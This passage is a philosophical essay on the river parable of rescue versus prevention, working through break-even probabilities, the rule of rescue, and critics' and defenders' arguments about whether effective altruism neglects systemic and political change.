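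The *break-even chance* is the smallest chance of success at which leaving, on average, saves as many lives as it loses. Here it is 30 divided by 3,650, or about 0.8 per cent. If all ten rescuers leave, 300 more people die, and the break-even chance rises to about 8 per cent. It rises much further if the fence soon fails.

| Who leaves for 30 days | How long the fence works | Extra deaths | Lives saved if it works | Break-even chance |
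|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rescuer | One year | 30 | 3,650 | 0.8% |
| All ten | One year | 300 | 3,650 | 8% |
| One rescuer | 30 days | 30 | 300 | 10% |
| All ten | 30 days | 300 | 300 | 100% |

The length of the trip matters just as much. If all ten rescuers needed two years to build the fence, 7,300 more people would drown in that time. Even if the rescuers were certain to succeed, the fence would have to last two years to make up for those deaths.

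It also matters whether other people are already building the fence. The rescuer then has to consider their *marginal contribution*, the difference one more person's effort makes given what everyone else is doing. Suppose the others have a 60 per cent chance of finishing a fence that would last a year. A rescuer who would raise that to 65 per cent should go and help, because five percentage points is far more than the 0.8 needed to break even. If they would raise it only to 60.5 per cent, they should keep pulling people out. If the fence is certain to go up anyway, the rescuer can only make it go up sooner. Each day gained saves ten people, so they would have to bring the date forward by at least three days to make up for the 30 deaths.

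The case for sending a scout in this example depends mainly on the assumption that one person can build a working fence in a month. A campaign against the tobacco industry takes many people many years, and the campaigners rarely know their chances to within a few percentage points. Still, the example shows that a small chance of success can be enough to justify sending one person but far too small to justify sending everyone.

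### The person already in the water

The calculation counts every death equally, whether or not the rescuers can see the victim, but most people don't feel that way. In *Bentham in a box* (1986), the ethicist Albert Jonsen compared people who assess medical technology to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to decide what to do by adding up benefits and harms. Jonsen called a feeling that interferes with such sums the *rule of rescue*. In *The rule of rescue* (2003), McKie and Richardson describe it as the imperative people feel to save identifiable individuals from avoidable death. It leads people to favour these individuals over "statistical" lives, those of people who will die but can't be identified in advance.

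One argument for the rule of rescue compares people one at a time. The man in the water will almost certainly die unless somebody pulls him out, while each person upstream faces only a small risk of falling in, so none of them has as strong a claim to help as he does. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, discusses this kind of appeal to individual claims alongside appeals to solidarity within a group. The argument is weak because ten people will drown tomorrow as surely as he would drown today, and their risk looks small only because nobody knows yet which ten.

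The argument against the rule of rescue is strongest when governments use it. Cookson and colleagues (2008), in *Public healthcare resource allocation and the Rule of Rescue*, doubt that national policy should exempt one group of unidentified people from the usual comparison with other uses of the money, since the exception would come at everyone else's expense. Unlike a rescuer on the riverbank, an agency deciding whether to fund an expensive cancer drug is choosing between groups of unidentified people. The future cancer patients are as anonymous as the people a smoking ban would save.

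This seems right, and it means the rule applies more strongly to the swimmer than to the health ministry. Stanley Cohen's fisherman, who ran upstream past a drowning man, could have pulled him out first. But in the parable there is always another person in the water, so a rescuer who treated the rule as absolute would never leave. A rescuer could instead give extra weight to the people in sight. Someone who thought it ten times worse to abandon a visible person than to fail an unknown one would need about an 8 per cent chance of success to justify going upstream alone, and about 82 per cent to justify taking all the other rescuers along.

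## What does the parable do in arguments over charity and systemic change?

Community organisers tell the river story to new recruits to explain why campaigning matters more than providing services. In *The Baby in the River Story*, an undated post on an anarchist group's website, Z recalls hearing it that way. In the story, a walker heads upstream, pulling babies out of a river, and soon reaches a bridge where someone is throwing them in. The walker can gather friends to pull out babies all day, put up flyers and hold teach-ins, or stop the person on the bridge. Pulling out babies stands for providing services, the flyers and teach-ins for educating the public, and stopping the person for campaigning to change a policy.

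Some organisers tell a version in which the walker finds the bridge quickly, saves babies on the way and has only one person to stop. This makes the choice between rescue and prevention far too easy, because a real campaign may take years and fail. These organisers also rank public education lower than McKinlay did.

Z came to doubt the story for another reason: nobody in it asks why the person is throwing babies. If a new thrower replaces each one campaigners stop, the source must be further upstream. Z considers corporate influence, then capitalism, which rewards corporations for behaving as they do, and suggests building an anarchist society instead. But Z admits to not knowing why there are so many throwers or how to stop them. Anyone who ranks actions by how far upstream they are will have this problem, because nearly every cause has an earlier one. A critic can therefore call almost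 any campaign superficial, even one that would stop babies from ending up in the river.

### The river and the pond

Philosophers who write about charity more often start from a pond than from the river. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) wrote about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. The passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter much less than a child's death. Singer argued that people ought to prevent very bad things when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant, no matter how far away the victim is or how many other people could help. On this principle, people in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief than they do.

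Singer's ideas helped inspire *effective altruism*, which is both a movement and, roughly, the view that resources set aside for helping others should go where they do the most good. Effective altruists are best known for supporting charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people.

In Singer's pond example, one passer-by finds one drowning child, and it doesn't matter how the child got there. The rescue only dirties the passer-by's clothes. In the river story, a rescuer who goes upstream leaves someone to drown. Singer used the pond to argue that people must help strangers, while people who tell the river story are arguing about how to help them. A person can therefore accept both, for example by giving a tenth of their income to political campaigns.

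A few writers have joined the two stories. In *what are all these children doing in my ponds*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the passer-by saves a child and sees a second pond with another child in it, and then a third. By noon the next day the rescuer has collapsed from exhaustion, and the next child is dead. Eventually the rescuer cuts down to an hour or two a day, or stops and wonders why there are so many children in ponds and what it would take to drain them. The post's author agrees with most of Singer's conclusions and objects only to the analogy, because rushing in works for a few ponds but not for millions. A commenter replied that everyone in the field already knows systemic change would be better in principle, but nobody is sure how to achieve it.

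Most critics of effective altruism argue about "root causes" and "symptoms" without using the story of the river or the drowning child. The river would suit their argument less well than it seems to. If "upstream" means acting earlier, a bed net is upstream because it stops mosquitoes from infecting people while they sleep, and a hospital bed is downstream. Nets are downstream only if "upstream" means larger or more political. Some effective altruists even see themselves as the people who leave the drowning child to build a fence.

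### Symptoms and structures

The *institutional critique* is the objection that effective altruism relieves symptoms and neglects the institutions that cause suffering. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made an early version of it in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her 2015 review of *Doing Good Better* by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. She writes that philosophers tend to leave the world as it is. In the passage that appears on e-flux, she complains that MacAskill's book "sidesteps any diagnosis" of the causes of global inequality and uses the word "oppression" just once.

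Lisa Herzog, another philosopher, made the complaint more general. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* quotes her charge that effective altruists "take the current institutional order as given" and so implicitly deny that anyone can transform it. Brian Leiter went furthest. In a passage quoted in Freiman's *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (2025), he asks what would happen if all of Singer's followers put their money, time and effort into radical reform of powerful capitalist countries. He thinks a massive forced redistribution of wealth would do far more good than charity, and adds that people who count only their own marginal contribution are bound to leave the economic system untouched.

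The objection is much older than effective altruism. Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, finds it in Mary Wollstonecraft, Kant, Marx, John Stuart Mill and Martin Luther King, who all argued that giving alms treats only the symptoms of a social disease. Lechterman calls this the *palliative critique* and adds that rescue can make the cause worse, a charge with no counterpart in the parable. When foreign donors provide free health services, a government is under less pressure to provide its own, and skilled staff may leave public agencies to work for the charities. Other countries have eliminated diseases such as malaria through public policy. Paraguay, for instance, was certified malaria-free in 2018.

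If donors weaken governments in this way, the rescuers are helping to keep people in the river. But Paraguay's success shows only that a competent government can eliminate malaria. It does not show that donated nets prevent a government from becoming competent. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for effective altruists, wrote in 2016 that it had little sense of how serious this concern was for the Against Malaria Foundation. Lechterman reasonably counts this uncertainty against GiveWell, but it is also a reason not to be confident that the harm is large.

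Lechterman doesn't think donors can solve the problem by moving their money into politics. Effective altruists often rely on randomised trials, which are much better suited to testing a deworming pill than a new constitution, so they would tend to pick superficial reforms. And when rich people spend more on advocacy, poorer people have less of a say.

Krämer and Fresia (2020), in *Some Thoughts on Effective Altruism*, are less worried about this. They work for the Guerrilla Foundation, which funds activists, and want about half of philanthropic money to go to small and unproven groups that "tackle the system rather than the symptoms". Their best example is their own early grant to the climate movement Extinction Rebellion. They made it because they trusted the founders, though they could not forecast what the movement would achieve. Extinction Rebellion then grew enormously, but they chose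 the example after it had succeeded, and they measure its success by new activists and declarations of a climate emergency, not by reduced emissions or lives saved.

They also ask why anyone would prolong the lives of people who may later die in the Mediterranean while fleeing drought and war. They want donors to think about the causes of those deaths, but the question is a bad argument against saving people from malaria. McKinlay conceded that somebody must meet people's immediate needs. Freiman quotes the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought it would be "grotesque" to refuse poor people money because one deplores the system that made them poor.

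### Would effective altruists notice?

In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, Berkey (2017) replies that the critics have not found a disagreement of principle. If changing an institution would do the most good, effective altruists should already be trying to change it. If it would not, the critics need to explain why anyone should choose it over something that would do more good. Berkey says effective altruists might have reason to spend most of their time and money on institutional reform, and notes that some already work on immigration, criminal justice and factory farming.

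Berkey also points out that reforms take a long time, so most of the people who benefit will not be those a donor could help today. A donor may still be right to choose the later group, but cannot claim to do so out of respect for the people who are poor now. This objection is close to the rule of rescue, except that Berkey uses it only to show that nobody is *obliged* to prefer reform.

Berkey's reply works as a defence of the principle, but it doesn't show that the movement follows it well. A village whose rule is "do whatever saves the most babies" can still go years without sending anyone upstream. Critics like Herzog were complaining about what effective altruists do in practice.

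Alexander Dietz questioned the principle itself. In his example, as Freiman describes it, two donors choose between GiveDirectly and a group that campaigns for looser immigration rules. Each gift to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. If both donors fund the campaign, it succeeds and millions escape poverty, but if only one does, it achieves nothing. A donor who expects the other to choose GiveDirectly does the most good by choosing it too. Both may therefore do the best they can as individuals and still help two people instead of millions. Dietz concludes that effective altruists also have obligations as a group, and suggests that each should ask which action is their part in the best plan for everyone.

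Broi answers that this advice is either useless or unnecessary. If the first donor doesn't trust the second to fund the campaign, thinking as a team gives no reason to fund it alone. If the first donor does trust the second, funding the campaign is already the best thing an individual can do. Donors in real life can also talk to each other, and an individual who wants to do the most good has every reason to do so. Effective altruists hold conferences and often argue online.

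Freiman proposes a contract for cases where talking isn't enough. Donors each pledge $5,000 to the campaign, and the money goes through only if pledges reach $10 million. Otherwise everyone gets the $5,000 back with a $200 bonus, which they can give to GiveDirectly. Even a pessimist then has a reason to pledge. But the scheme needs a rich and confident organiser, because if 1,999 people pledge and the 2,000th does not, the organiser owes them $399,800 in bonuses.

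Broi thinks Dietz was close to a better criticism, of the movement's methods. Effective altruists usually assume *diminishing marginal returns*, meaning that each extra pound spent on a problem does less good than the one before. They therefore look for neglected problems and start with the cheapest opportunities. In a talk reprinted in the movement's handbook, Owen Cotton-Barratt compared this to prospectors picking gold nuggets off the ground before they dig.

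Donors who each choose the best opportunity within their own budget can miss a much better one that works only if they fund it together from the start. In Broi's example, one donor to an ordinary charity does 0.6 units of good, and two donors do 1 unit between them because returns diminish. A large reform does nothing with one donor's money but 2 units of good with both. Donors who choose separately will fund the charity and do 1 unit of good, and they may never work out what they could have done by pooling or saving their money. The charity could also make the reform harder. Broi cites Joshua Kissel's suggestion that when a charity offers a service, the people most likely to lobby the government for it lobby the charity instead.

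This is the most useful version of the critique, because effective altruists could accept it without giving up any of their beliefs. Broi acknowledges that an uncontroversial example of such a reform is hard to find. Even when a law needs a certain amount of support to pass, campaigners rarely know how much, and each further donation may add less to its *chance* of passing than the last. So Broi has shown that effective altruists might overlook a good reform, but not that they have.

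### The lake, the fence and the lifeguard

Freiman, a defender of effective altruism, offers the closest parallel to the river story in this debate. He imagines hundreds of children drowning in an enormous lake while the community organises volunteers to build a fence around it. A newcomer can help build the fence or become a lifeguard. An extra lifeguard will save several children, but an extra builder will make no real difference. There will be either enough builders without the newcomer or too few even with the newcomer. Freiman concludes that the newcomer should spend all their volunteering time as a lifeguard.

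The argument has three premises:

1. Whatever time or money people devote to helping others, they should use it to do as much good as they can. Freiman takes no position on how much they should devote.
2. An extra lifeguard saves lives, and an extra builder does not.
3. Giving to an effective charity is like being a lifeguard, and political activism is usually like building the fence.

If all three are true, even a moderate critic who asks donors to spend a little of their budget on politics is asking them to let people die for nothing. Freiman spends little time on the extreme view that *all* help should go to root causes. As far as he can tell, nobody holds it, and it would forbid freeing a wrongly convicted prisoner unless that also fixed the courts.

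Freiman applies the argument to Harriett, a heart surgeon who operates for free. Suppose health care reform is the best way to prevent deaths from poor access to care. Harriett could spend some hours researching the candidates and voting for the one with the best record on medical care, but her vote would not change the result, and a patient she could have saved in that time would die. Freiman thinks she should operate. He gives a similar answer to Julia Maskivker, who argues that the duty to help others includes a duty to vote well. If the fence already has enough builders, a lifeguard who joins them lets a child drown to give one builder a longer lunch break.

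Freiman argues against Leiter that what a person should do depends on what other people are doing. Singer made the same point in 1972 in response to the argument that nobody need give more than £5 to Bengal because £5 from everyone would be enough. That amount would be enough only if everyone gave, and not everyone was going to. Freiman says that one more revolutionary will not help if there are too few to overthrow capitalism, and is not needed if there are plenty. One objection is that nobody would build the fence if everyone thought like this. Freiman replies that everyone would starve if everyone became a neurosurgeon, but that is no reason not to become one.

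The neurosurgeon is a poor comparison. If too many farmers became surgeons, food would run short and each remaining farmer would matter more, so people would have a growing reason to go back to farming. At Freiman's lake, an extra builder is useless whether there are many others or few, so people have no such reason to go back to building the fence, and children keep drowning.

Most of the argument depends on the second premise, which leaves out the case between "more than enough" and "too few", where the fence needs exactly one more builder. Volunteers usually don't know how many others will turn up, so each has some chance of being that builder. Suppose the fence needs 100 builders and would save 1,000 children, while a lifeguard would save three. Building is then the better choice if the newcomer's chance of being the deciding builder is above 0.3 per cent. If the newcomer thinks that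 any number of other builders from 0 to 199 is equally likely, the chance that exactly 99 turn up is one in 200, or 0.5 per cent. Joining the builders would save five children on average, so the newcomer should build.

The answer changes if the newcomer has different beliefs. If the newcomer has good reason to expect about 20 other builders, the chance of completing the fence is close to zero and lifeguarding is better. Lifeguarding is also better if 150 builders have already arrived. Freiman can stipulate that the newcomer knows the number of builders, but a stipulation about a lake doesn't establish that political work is hopeless.

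Freiman accepts the point in places. In his notes he allows that someone could have good reason to join a revolution close to its tipping point, and he mentions writers who think that voting in an American swing state does a lot of expected good, although he disputes this elsewhere. He uses the same reasoning for his contract, saying that a good enough chance of pushing the pledges over the threshold is worth more than saving one life. Berkey also observes that effective altruists already support work against threats to humanity's survival that is unlikely to succeed but would do enormous good if it did, so they can't consistently dismiss a political campaign just because it will probably fail.

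Freiman's argument is stronger when it comes to anticapitalist revolution. He cites GiveWell's figure that $2 billion in donations will save more than 200,000 lives, and asks critics to show that the same money would have done more good if spent on anticapitalist activism. None of the critics he discusses has offered even a rough probability of success. His demand for evidence favours work that is easy to measure, but a critic could meet it with a plausible estimate. Broi suggests that donors make this kind of estimate when they ask how much a gift raises a candidate's chance of winning.

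Freiman himself wants effective altruists to work upstream through politics, by seeking more government money for pandemic prevention. He argues that pandemics are very costly (he cites an estimate of $16 trillion for COVID-19 in the United States), that prevention is short of funds, and that voters are unlikely to notice a small change in a $6 trillion budget. Like Berkey, he thinks effective altruists should pursue a reform whenever it does the most good.

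### Good, or best?

Effective altruists have also argued about root causes among themselves. One of them, writing online in defence of rescue, imagined a bystander who refuses to call an ambulance for a man bleeding from a gunshot wound because it would do nothing about gun violence. The writer added that people can solve a problem without addressing its root cause. Health workers eradicated smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people, even though its deepest cause, the evolution of dangerous viruses, continues.

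Both examples are persuasive against someone who thinks rescue is worthless. But as other effective altruists replied, showing that rescue is good doesn't show that it is the best use of the money, which is the standard effective altruists set themselves. One of them gave the example of a cholera outbreak from a contaminated well, where a donor could pay for doctors and supplies for as long as the outbreak lasted, or pay once to find and replace the well. The same person mentioned the abolition of slavery as a case where structural reform was plainly the right answer. These examples are stronger than most of the critics' own because they name a cause and a remedy, though both are easier to choose in hindsight, when we already know that the abolitionists won.

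People disagree about what a root cause is. When Schwiecker (2020) posted Krämer and Fresia's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter Michael Dickens asked why AI safety work, which might remove the causes of all suffering, did not count as addressing root causes. Another commenter, Alex319, suggested an answer using factory farming, which exists because people want meat, because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and because producers care about cost and not about animals. Effective altruists who fund plant-based meat are working on the cost, while Krämer and Fresia probably think the root is what producers care about. All three causes are necessary, so removing any one would be enough to end factory farming. If that is right, the producers' indifference may be the most blameworthy cause without being the best one to work on.

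Asking about root causes can still help someone find a better option. One effective altruist recalled making small donations for bed nets and urging others to give, without ever asking what was holding up malaria vaccines. This person now thought that lobbying to speed up the vaccines might have saved more lives.
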